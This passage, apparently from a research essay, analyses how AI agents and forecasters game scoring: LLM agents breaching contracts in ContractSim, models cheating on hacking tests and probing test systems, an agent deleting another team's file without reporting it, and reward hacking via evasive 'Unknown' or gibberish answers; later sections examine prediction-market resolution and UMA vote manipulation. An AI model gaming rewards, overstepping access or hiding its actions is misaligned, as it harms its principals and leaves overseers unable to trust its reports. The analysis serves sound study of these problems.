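|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 89.6% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Customer, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 96.3% | 0% | 3.8% |
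| Customer, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 94.9% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Supplier, Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 89.3% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| Supplier, Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 27.6% | 65.5% | 6.9% |
| Supplier, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 50.0% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically waited until all the food had arrived and then withheld the last payment. The supplier had nothing left to deliver, so it couldn't retaliate. The model earned about 6% more this way than a program that kept to the contract whenever it could.

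Few of these breaches came from misunderstandings or impossible contracts. The contract-keeping program failed to meet the supplier's obligations in only 2.8% of games, and breach rates stayed about the same when the researchers made contracts easier to fulfil. Gemini's breaches as a supplier don't fit any of the three explanations. It usually planned to comply but had run out of ingredients or cash, and it ended up poorer than the contract-keeping program. A simple count of breaches would not have distinguished this ordinary incompetence from bad faith.

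The sorting is uncertain. The model did it in a single pass and had to leave out 63 of the 162 breaches GPT-5.6 Sol committed as a customer, because they came with no usable reasoning.

A more basic objection is that the agents did what they were told. Their instructions were to get the best result for themselves, and the simulation had no courts and no future business to lose. A principal who meant those instructions literally got what she wanted, at the supplier's expense. Most companies presumably want their agents to pay the bills without being told, and by that standard the failure to pay the supplier is a case of drift. But the experiment can't show how the same models would act for a company that had given no instructions either way.

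### What an explicit ban changes

One way to tell whether an agent misunderstood the task or exploited a loophole is to forbid the shortcut. An agent that didn't know the shortcut was off limits should then stop using it. If an agent keeps using it, unclear wording is a much less plausible explanation.

In ContractSim, Sajja and Zimmermann either told the agents not to breach first or said they would deal with the same partner again. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but earnings fell too. Customers' earnings dropped to about those of the contract-keeping program, and suppliers' earnings ended up substantially below the program's. The promise of repeat business was only a statement in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence of how agents would respond to real courts or reputations.

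Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried increasingly strict instructions on 22 models across 23 hacking tasks. Without a warning, 37.1% of the models' apparent successes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the overall rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with a warning than without one. Some of the cheating also moved from web searches to probing the systems that ran the test. In the text games, an explicit ban on hacking also reduced it but did not end it.

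So most of the cheating depended on the absence of a clear rule. That doesn't mean most of it was innocent, because an agent could know what the principal wanted and still treat her silence as permission. The bans show that clear instructions are worth writing, although some agents will ignore them.

Asking the agent afterwards is less informative. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often insisted that it had been allowed. AISI accepts that some may have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed. In other cases, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. Often its reasoning did not discuss the action at all.

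### How much depends on training

Wang and Huang use a multi-task model to describe reward hacking as a structural result of limited evaluation. Other factors seem to matter too, because 20 models cheated at very different rates on the same tests in results that the AI security company Gray Swan published in December 2026.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent shouldn't cross. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

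| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). All 20 models faced the same scenarios, so differences between scenarios can't explain why one model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. Even two Google DeepMind models differed by almost 55 percentage points.

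Training is a likely reason for the differences between models. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, play a large part. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from AISI's hacking tests that were much closer together, based on 475 runs per model: 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. But those models came from only two developers, the same two that did best in Gray Swan's tests.

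*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) shows how a flawed reward can lead a model to cheat. The researchers left the model unchanged and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to earn a higher reward. In one task, the first model had to build a chain of linked words and then criticise its own answer. The grader also read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score. The rewritten instructions led the model to stop admitting flaws, and they often described the trick openly. When the researchers had those passages removed, the model cheated less and did better by the standard they actually cared about.

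This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Most runs explicitly asked for exploits, and the researchers said which exploit to remove. Ordinary training changes billions of numbers inside a model, so nobody can remove an exploit learned that way by deleting a sentence.

The structure of the task also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games as a customer and 29% as a supplier. The customer's last payment came after the last delivery, which gave it an easy opportunity to cheat. The story around a task can matter too. Sajja and Zimmermann changed the setting of one version of ContractSim from catering to renting out AI services. They also changed the size of the sums, but kept the economics the same. Claude Opus 5's rate of first breaches rose from 32% to 57%, averaged over both roles and several kinds of partner.

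The spread in Gray Swan's results can also be reconciled with Wang and Huang's model, in which the distortion depends on how much the agent is motivated by its score. AI models trained differently could differ greatly in that motivation. The results do count against the stronger claim that about the same amount of cheating is inevitable whatever developers do.

A low cheating rate doesn't prove that a developer has solved the problem. If a model cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, its score would be only 4%. Stronger models may also cheat less simply because they find the tasks easy. When Gabor and colleagues compared ten models under a common setup, Anthropic's newer reasoning models cheated less than its older ones. But the tasks were no harder for the newer models, so those models may still cheat on harder tasks that the comparison didn't include.

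The published rates also don't distinguish between the three explanations. The agent that deleted the other team's file may have overlooked that they were using it, or it may have known and put the storage target first. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its files would want to know which, because a warning label on the file would help only if the agent had overlooked that it was in use.

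## Annulled questions and answers that escape scoring

An agent that can't meet a criterion may still avoid failing it, because resolvers sometimes decline to give an answer. Each way of declining benefits someone, but platforms still need one. If the organisers cancel a football match, a question about who won has no right answer, and forcing an answer would reward whoever best guessed what the resolver would do.

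### What platforms do

Until April 2023, Metaculus labelled every question it couldn't resolve "Ambiguous". It then added "Annulled" for cases where the problem lies in the question rather than the facts. It doesn't score questions with either label, so that nobody gets a bad score for a reasonable reading of unclear criteria.

One question asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The author didn't know that Facebook already had one. Metaculus took the question to be about the first such feature, which had come before the question opened, and resolved it as Ambiguous. Under the present definitions, "Annulled" seems to fit better, since nobody doubted what Facebook had done. A forecaster who had found the existing feature got no credit for it. An onlooker commenting on Astral Codex Ten was "especially disappointed" that a favourite question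 from 2025, about an "AI starbucks order", was also annulled.

0xkowloon's *Market Resolution* lists yes, no, unknown and too early as the four answers open to Polymarket's voters. According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, "unknown" is rare and pays 50 cents on every share, Yes or No. "Too early" only rejects the proposed answer and leaves the market open. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an unofficial archive, describes a market on whether another commercial airline evacuation would happen before March. Somebody proposed No just after midnight Eastern Time on 1 March, but it was still 28 February in Hawaii, where an evacuation would have counted.

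A default answer is another way to avoid annulment. According to the same archive, markets on executive orders resolve to No if the order hasn't appeared in the official register by noon the next day, even if the president signed it. This rule always produces an answer, though the answer is sometimes false.

Polymarket has also occasionally refunded the losing side when a vote contradicted what the company had meant, while leaving the official result in place, according to Polymarket Guide's *Polymarket and UMA*. It does this less often now. Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage* reports that the company declined to issue refunds after a disputed $7 million market about Ukraine.

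### Which questions get scored

Leaving questions unscored can change which forecast scores best. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. The resolver annuls the question 40% of the time if the event happens and 10% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because the event tends to happen in ways the question's author didn't foresee. Out of 100 such questions, the event happens in 60, of which 36 are scored. It doesn't happen in the other 40, of which 36 are also scored. The event therefore happened in half of the scored questions.

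A forecaster who honestly says 60% can expect a Brier score of $0.5\times0.16+0.5\times0.36=0.26$ on the scored questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 50%, and a reader who treats it as the probability of the event will be off by ten percentage points.

More generally, let $p$ be the chance of the event, $n_1$ the chance of annulment if it happens, and $n_0$ the chance of annulment if it doesn't. The odds that score best are

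$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-n_1}{1-n_0}.$$

In the example this is $1.5\times0.6/0.9=1$, or even odds. If the two annulment rates are equal, the second fraction is 1 and the forecasts aren't distorted, however many questions the resolver annuls. So the overall annulment rate is a poor measure of the distortion. A platform that annuls 20% of its questions at random distorts forecasts less than one that annuls 5%, all of them questions where the event happened.

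Metaculus warns question writers about the extreme case, in which a question has no clear way to resolve as No. The only realistic outcomes are then Yes and Annulled, so $n_0$ is 1 and the best forecast is 100% even if the event is very unlikely. A question about whether the world will end this year has the opposite problem, because nobody would be left to score a Yes.

Sometimes the selection is deliberate. Metaculus runs paired questions such as "If it rains today, will it rain tomorrow?" and "If it doesn't rain today, will it rain tomorrow?", and annuls one of them once the day is over. This is harmless because readers know what each forecast is conditional on. A forecast on an ordinary question that might be annulled is also conditional on the resolver finding the question answerable, but few readers have that in mind.

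Single forecasts can go unscored in the same way. Metaculus scores forecasters for each day until a question closes. Suppose an author adds a clause that closes the question one week before the event, whenever it happens. A forecast made on 1 June would go unscored if the event happened by 8 June but would count if it didn't, so forecasters would do best to state a probability that is too low. Metaculus ignores such clauses unless the event's timing has no bearing on the outcome.

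### Who gains from a non-answer

Forecasters on Metaculus can usually do little to get a question annulled, but traders have more reason to try. Suppose the facts behind a market are almost settled, so Yes trades at 98 cents and No at 2 cents. The table shows what one share would pay under four possible endings.

| Trader | Ruled Yes | Ruled 50-50 | Stakes returned | Settled at the last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
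| Bought No early, at 60 cents | 0 | 50 | 60 | 2 |
| Bought No late, at 2 cents | 0 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Bought Yes early, at 40 cents | 100 | 50 | 40 | 98 |
| Bought Yes late, at 98 cents | 100 | 50 | 98 | 98 |

A 50-50 ruling multiplies the value of every No share by 25, from 2 cents to 50. Somebody with 10,000 shares worth 200 dollars would receive 5,000 dollars, paid for by the holders of Yes. Returning the stakes removes the profit for people who bought No late, but people who bought it early would prefer a refund even to a 50-50 ruling. Settling at the last price, as Kalshi did with Cardi B, leaves nobody with much to gain from ambiguity at this stage. However, it gives traders a reason to manipulate the last price, and the exchange has to decide when to stop trading.

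It doesn't cost much to seek a 50-50 ruling. Polymarket sends a market to a vote after two disputes, each of which normally requires a bond of 750 dollars. Suppose a trader holds 20,000 No shares worth 1 cent each and posts both bonds herself. If the voters choose Yes, she loses 1,500 dollars, and if they choose 50-50, she collects 10,000. Since she could have sold her shares for 200 dollars, disputing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of a 50-50 ruling is more than about 15%, even if she considers the question clear herself.

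A disputer can also profit without holding any shares. If the voters rule that a proposal was too early, the disputer gets half of the proposer's bond, just as if the proposal had been false. With bonds of 750 dollars, the disputer wins 375 or loses 750, and so profits on average if the chance of success is above two-thirds. Polymarket Guide mentions complaints about "dispute hunting", in which people challenge answers that nobody seriously doubts, on the grounds that the named source hasn't been updated yet.

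Delay also benefits the losing side. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out" by 28 February, with more than $115 million wagered. As of 3 March nobody had been paid, because traders were still contesting the timeline of the attack to protect their profits.

When a trader demands that a market be resolved N/A, Manifold's version of annulment, the demand is good evidence of which side the trader is on but poor evidence of whether the market should be annulled. A commenter on Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* concluded that such a demand strongly suggests the market shouldn't be annulled. That goes too far, because people who lose money when a question really was ambiguous will also demand an annulment.

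The two distortions can combine. Suppose the clinic's AI has a monthly target and meets it in six months out of ten. If it gets the list withheld in three of the four bad months, it raises its success rate from 60% to 86% (six of seven scored months) without treating any more patients.

### How many questions fail

The AI-written questions of Bosse and colleagues show how hard it is to prevent annulments by careful drafting. A draft was kept only if separate AI agents rated it "great" for quality and again for lack of ambiguity, and thought it "very certainly" possible to resolve automatically. The 1,499 questions kept were all due to resolve by the end of 2025.

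Three of the 100 questions that an expert checked needed annulling. One was bad luck, caused by a government shutdown, but the other two were drafting mistakes, because the sources that the criteria allowed had never published the data. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this sample that 3.9% of their questions need annulling, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

They compare this with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human question-writers. The evidence that it exceeds them is thin, because the interval includes 8%. Their questions also ran for three months at most, whereas some on Metaculus run for years, and Metaculus says that good questions are harder to write over longer horizons.

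An annulment rate also depends on how readily the resolver annuls questions. Bosse and colleagues resolved all 1,499 questions with three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and used an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 when the three disagreed. This system annulled five questions, or 0.3%. If the estimate of 3.9% is right, about 58 should have been annulled, though the interval runs from 16 to 126. The system annulled one of the three bad questions that the expert found.

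All five annulments came from Opus 4.5. Bosse and colleagues say the Gemini agents alone would have annulled nothing because they tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. One question asked whether the US transport department would list any new road-safety grants on its website between two dates. The Gemini agent answered from the current page because its "last updated" date fell within the period. Opus 4.5, depending on its instructions, either recognised that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates.

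The annulment rate is a poor target for anyone who wants better questions, because a resolver that never annuls would bring it to zero however bad the questions were. Expert forecasters who read 149 of the surviving questions judged 12 of them, about 8%, to be ambiguous or otherwise flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. That is twice the estimated annulment rate, perhaps because the experts were too strict, or because a flawed question often still gets a clear answer when events don't expose the flaw.

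Unanswerable questions that nobody annuls get a Yes or No label in the data. These labels may well lean towards No, since an agent that searches for an obscure event and finds nothing will tend to conclude that it didn't happen.

### Answers that nobody can score

A model in training can escape scoring even when a question isn't annulled, by leaving out the probability. Turtel and colleagues found that their forecasting model sometimes did this, and they describe two ways to score it. "Strict" scoring, which they used in training, gives a malformed answer the worst possible Brier score, 1. "Soft" scoring, which they used for evaluation, gives it 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

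A well-calibrated forecaster gains nothing from soft scoring, because if she believes $q$ and reports it, her expected Brier score is $q(1-q)$, which is never above 0.25. But an overconfident model that says 90% about events that happen half the time has an expected score of $0.5\times0.01+0.5\times0.81=0.41$, so it would do much better to produce gibberish. Soft scoring therefore most benefits models that produce gibberish on the questions they would have got badly wrong.

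Soft scoring would do more harm in training. One of Turtel and colleagues' algorithms samples four answers to each question and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Suppose three of the answers say 90%, the fourth is gibberish, and the event doesn't happen. With soft scoring, where lower scores are better, the three answers score 0.81 each and the gibberish scores 0.25, for an average of 0.67. The gibberish beats the average by 0.42, so training would make gibberish more likely. With strict scoring, the gibberish scores 1, which is worse than the average of 0.86.

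Strict scoring constrains only the final number. Without further safeguards, one version of the model switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or left its reasoning in fragments. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, unwanted foreign text and missing explanations, which made these problems less common but did not eliminate them.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, extended the strict approach to five scoring rules, making an invalid answer at least as bad as the worst valid one under each. The logarithmic score has no worst value, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens loses infinitely many points. They therefore limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which puts the worst valid score at about −6.9, and scored invalid answers at −8. After training, at most 0.27% of forecasts were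 missing, but the untrained model had left out only 0.02%, so this was a weak test of the penalty.

They also left out any question they couldn't resolve unambiguously. This keeps wrong answers out of the training data, but it selects questions in the same way annulment does. If one outcome tends to be harder to resolve clearly than the other, the model will learn to underestimate that outcome's probability.

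### Saying "Unknown"

Many questions ask for a name or a fact instead of a yes or no, such as "Who will be confirmed as the new prime minister of Ukraine?" A model can then give an answer and its confidence that the answer is right. This creates a new way to cheat, because the model chooses the answer on which its confidence is judged. It can be perfectly calibrated by giving a hopeless answer and assigning it 0% confidence.

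Whether that increases the expected reward depends on how the reward is defined. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The table shows how the expected reward for a model that reports its confidence honestly varies with the probability that its answer is right.

| Reward | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only: $-(q-c)^2$ | 0 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.09 |
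| One point for a right answer: $c-(q-c)^2$ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Two points for a right answer: $2c-(q-c)^2$ | 0 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| One point, with the logarithmic score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.19 | 0.57 |

Under the first reward, a deliberately wrong answer scores as well as one that is sure to be right, and better than any answer that might be either. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used this reward to train a model on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. The model had already learned to answer about 63% of the questions correctly, but it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which brought its accuracy to 0% and earned it a perfect Brier score.

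The remedy is the second reward, which adds a point for being right. If a model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $p$ as its confidence, its expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This always rises with $p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model gives the best answer available and reports its confidence accurately. On HotpotQA, the model trained this way was right 62.1% of the time, almost as often as a model rewarded only for right answers (63.0%). Its stated confidence was off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 37 for the other model.

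The same reward worked less well on harder questions. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used it to train a model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles. They call it the "Brier score only" reward, although it includes the point for a right answer. The model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.

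A real guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "Unknown", but only by 0.01, and a model that learns from a limited number of noisy examples can easily fail to learn such a small difference. Chandak and colleagues added a second point for right answers, which raised the difference to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples. Accuracy improved, and the Brier score got no worse. The reward therefore needs to favour honest effort over evasion by a margin large enough for the model to learn.

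The logarithmic score has a worse problem. In the last row of the table, even an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores less than a hopeless one, and a sincere answer scores more only once its chance of being right reaches about 65%. The point for being right can't make up for this, because the logarithmic penalty grows so steeply near zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a fixed bonus works for every question only if the scoring rule is bounded in the relevant way, as the Brier score is, so no finite bonus is enough for the logarithmic score.

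One test of this used a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With so little information, it could rarely be 65% sure. The model trained with the logarithmic score almost always answered −1, which wasn't one of the options, with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%. A model trained with the Brier score and the same bonus kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

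Damani and colleagues describe this as an intentionally incorrect answer, but the instructions had told the model that it could answer −1 with zero confidence if it was really unsure. The model came to give this permitted answer to nearly every question. The task is therefore a good demonstration of what the reward favours, but weaker evidence that models will invent such a trick themselves.

The failure didn't appear on HotpotQA. A model trained with the logarithmic score was right 59.5% of the time, slightly less than the 62.1% with the Brier score, and showed no sign of giving up. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The lack of a ready-made way to give up may also have mattered, though the model trained for calibration alone found one on the same dataset. HotpotQA also has many questions that the model can answer with high confidence.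 Sincere answers to those earn more reward than giving up, which may have kept the model answering.

Scoring an evasion the same as a wrong answer has its own drawback, because sometimes the principal needs to hear "I don't know". A model that gets one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise has an incentive to guess. Some researchers instead give a model half a point for admitting that it doesn't know. It should then answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and the principal can move that threshold by changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA and then told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was 62.1%, but its stated confidence was still off by 31 percentage points. The model had learned whether its chance of being right was above or below the threshold, but little about how far above or below.

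## Who decides the outcome, and how the decision can be captured

Scoring formulas take the resolver's verdict as given. An agent that can influence the verdict can therefore score better without improving its forecasts or its work. The clinic's AI, for example, has only one official to persuade. How hard it is to get a false ruling depends mostly on what the resolver stands to gain or lose, and on whether anyone can overrule it.

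### Four kinds of resolver

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the resolver's work into finding a candidate answer and checking it. (An oracle is whatever tells a market how an event turned out.) A data feed does both automatically. A program might read the price of bitcoin from several named exchanges at noon and pay traders accordingly. Nobody can sway the result by arguing, but the program can settle only questions already reduced to a number in a known place, so it couldn't have decided whether Zelensky wore a suit.

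Kalshi's own staff decide outcomes. According to Kota, an operations team checks each outcome against the sources named in the contract, and a committee reviews ambiguous cases. Staff can interpret any rule, but every market takes up their time and customers have to trust a single company. Liu and colleagues rate this design as safe from manipulation, which amounts to assuming that the company is honest. The provisions in Kalshi's Cardi B contract contradicted each other. Three months later, Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for Barron's, quoted a Kalshi spokesperson as saying that its contracts "contain provisions for all possible event scenarios".

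Polymarket has used votes by UMA token holders since 2022, though its newer US platform doesn't. Language models, which can read any rule, are another option. UMA has built a bot that costs about half a cent per question.

| Resolver | What it can settle | Cost per question | How to get a false ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Questions about a number in a known place | Almost nothing | Distort the number |
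| Platform's staff | Any question | Staff time, every time | Persuade or bribe the staff |
| Token-holder vote | Any question | Little, unless somebody objects | Buy, bribe or persuade enough votes |
| Language model | Any question, with varying accuracy | From under a cent to about 20 cents | Shape the evidence it reads |

### How a UMA vote works

UMA calls its system an "optimistic oracle" because it treats a proposed answer as correct unless somebody objects. After somebody proposes an outcome and posts a bond, others have between two hours and two days to challenge it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposed outcome becomes the ruling.

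On Polymarket, the first challenge leads to a new proposal, and the second leads to a vote. This process was still in use in December 2026. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that a market went to final review that month after people had challenged two proposals of Yes.

To vote, people buy UMA tokens and stake them, which means locking them up as a deposit they can partly lose. Each token carries one vote, and an answer needs 65% to win. Voting takes 48 to 96 hours, and trading on Polymarket continues during that time. Voters debate on the chat platform Discord, but the system keeps their votes hidden until voting ends. It then takes some of the losing voters' stake and gives it to the winners.

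This penalty encourages honesty only if voters expect the truth to win. Suppose a voter is certain that the right answer is No but thinks there is a 70% chance that Yes will win. If the reward for voting with the majority equals the penalty for voting with the minority, she does better by voting Yes. Her knowledge of the event helps her only to predict how others will vote.

Devor describes a vote in which signals from powerful participants seemed to matter a great deal. About $12 million depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced on Discord that they were voting Yes, and the price of Yes rose to 96.5 cents without any new report of a conversation. Polymarket then posted a clarification that there was no consensus of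 credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved No.

A voter with that much influence could buy Yes shares, make the announcement and sell at the higher price, making a profit without winning the vote. Devor doesn't report that this voter did so.

### The minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. Trading volume had reached about $7 million. Liu and colleagues use this market as their main example of a failed settlement. Somebody proposed settling it as Yes although there was no qualifying agreement. Others challenged the proposal, but the voters upheld it.

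The correct ruling was "too early", which would have kept the market open. Instead, people holding No lost their money. Liu and colleagues cite a news report in which Polymarket called this an "unprecedented" governance attack by a UMA whale, a very large token holder.

Unlike the suit market dispute, this one didn't depend on an ambiguous word. Public evidence showed that the ruling was wrong, but traders could not appeal, because UMA's rules define the winning vote as the correct answer. UMA has no separate body, comparable to a court of appeal, that checks a final vote against the facts.

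The case is weaker evidence about why people voted as they did. Some may have had money on Yes, some may have misread the situation, and others may have expected the whale to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. A large holder could gain this last group's votes without paying them.

### How often disputes happen

Published dispute rates range from about 0.2% to 1.5%, partly because they count different things. Polymarket told Devor what share of its markets went to a UMA vote. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted disputes and proposed answers in blockchain records. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) counted markets disputed at least once.

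| Source | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, quoted by Devor | Markets that went to a vote, over 12 months to spring 2026 | 0.21% |
| Jia and colleagues | 4,334 disputes out of 2,123,464 proposals, up to September 2026 | 0.20% |
| Wen and colleagues | 558 disputed markets out of 140,582, up to October 2025 | 0.40% |
| Kota | Disputed UMA proposals, citing UMA's 2024 documentation | About 1.5% |

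All the counts specific to Polymarket are under 1%. The 1.5% figure is older and covers UMA's whole system, which may include proposals from other customers. The rate on Polymarket has probably fallen because the number of markets grew faster than the number of disputes. There were 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. The counts still aren't fully consistent. If every vote requires two disputes, votes should be much rarer than disputes, but the first two rates are almost the same.

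More than half of the disputes that reach a vote appear to be routine. Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in Yes, 19% in No and 2% in "unknown". People who propose an answer too early are usually impatient, and a vote is a reasonable way to correct the mistake.

However, a rate per market gives a tiny market the same weight as a huge one. Wen and colleagues put the trading volume in disputed markets at 972 million dollars by October 2025, and the suit market alone would account for about a quarter of that. A low dispute rate also doesn't guarantee a low error rate, since a wrong proposal becomes final if nobody notices it or thinks it worth posting a 750-dollar bond to dispute it.

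### Voters with money on the answer

Devor took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had decided over four months. In 36 of them, at least one voter had an active bet. All of these voters voted in line with their bets.

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, a Wall Street Journal investigation by Osipovich and Kessler (2026), also examined the voters. It found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome.

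The difference between 72% in Barron's and about 20% in the Journal is too large to be chance. The two newspapers may have defined a stake differently or used different methods to link wallets to trading accounts, and Barron's looked at a fairly short period. Both figures support the claim that voters with bets are common, but neither is a precise estimate.

It is also unclear how much the bets affected the votes. Someone who honestly thinks the answer is Yes will tend to bet on Yes and vote for Yes, so perfect agreement between bets and votes doesn't prove corruption. A better test would compare these voters with people who voted on the same questions but had no bets on them.

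UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted voters' votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". Even if that is true, it doesn't show that voters with bets couldn't decide a closer case. Polymarket replied that the penalty for incorrect votes gives people a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever else they own. But, as described above, the penalty falls on the minority even when the minority is right.

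Votes are weighted by tokens held, so a few large holders can strongly influence the outcome. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. In a snapshot of one voting round on Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard*, 17 of the 332 people who had voted so far held 93.8% of the votes. A lopsided result is therefore weak evidence of broad agreement. Yellow reports that in a 2026 dispute, 87% of the votes supported counting a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government as the ceasefire in the question, but those votes could have come from a handful of people.

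One UMA voter, known as "Scout", told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to resolve, and Webull reports that he defended the practice. A financial stake gives a voter a reason to spend time reading the rules and checking the evidence, but also a reason to favour one reading and to ask others to do so. DL News saw chat logs in which a token holder said that prominent bettors frequently asked for votes in line with their bets. Two bettors it named denied contacting token holders, and Lambur said that his team didn't know of anyone doing so.

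*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling questions is open to manipulation.

### What a false ruling should cost

Liu and colleagues state a condition under which nobody can profit from corrupting a vote. Let $\pi$ be the most that anyone could gain from a false ruling, $W$ the value of all the stake behind the vote, and $\alpha$ the fraction of it that an attacker needs to control. The vote is secure if

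$$\alpha W\ge\pi,$$

provided that everyone who votes for the false answer loses the stake they used.

Suppose an event has clearly happened, so No shares trade at 3 cents. A group buys one million of them for 30,000 dollars. If it can get the question resolved to No, it receives a million dollars, for a profit of 970,000. With UMA's threshold of 65%, the stake behind the vote has to be worth at least

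$$\frac{970{,}000}{0.65}\approx1.49\text{ million dollars}.$$

The group would then have to risk 970,000 dollars of stake to make 970,000 dollars. This holds whether the voters own the shares themselves or a trader pays them for their votes, because $\pi$ includes all the money there is to divide.

UMA appears to pass this test easily if judged by the stake needed to win a vote, but a group that wins with a false answer doesn't lose that stake. Betmoar's snapshot shows 19.8 million staked tokens, of which an answer needed about 12.85 million to win. At the price of 51 cents that Devor gives for May 2026, those 12.85 million tokens would be worth about 6.6 million dollars. UMA fines only the losing side, so the group would keep its tokens and collect some from the people who voted honestly.

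What remains is the threat that a scandal would lower the value of the token. To cost the group 970,000 dollars, the price would have to fall by about 15%. That could happen, but the deterrent is the same size whether the group stands to gain a thousand dollars or ten million. The token had already lost 98% of its value since 2021, and UMA's entire market value was about 46 million dollars in May 2026. The Iran contracts alone had drawn more than seven times that amount in trading by mid-June. (Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, since people can trade the same share many times.)

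Buying the vote would still be difficult. An outsider who staked new tokens would also increase the total staked, so they would need about 37 million tokens to reach 65%. That is roughly two-fifths of all tokens in existence, and buying so many would push up the price. It is much cheaper for someone who already has a large stake to persuade a few others.

Liu and colleagues checked the condition for 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets. They used each market's open interest, the total value of the positions that traders still held, as an upper limit on what an attacker could gain. In 24 markets, the required stake was more than all UMA voters had staked. This test favours UMA because it assumes that corrupt voters would lose their stake.

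A stake can also be too small because it covers several votes at once. Suppose the same 1.49 million dollars backs two markets like the one above. A group that corrupts both gains 1.94 million dollars but can lose its 970,000 only once. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each market's required stake among its voters in proportion to their votes, then add up each voter's shares across the markets. If any voter's total exceeds what they have staked, some markets have to wait.

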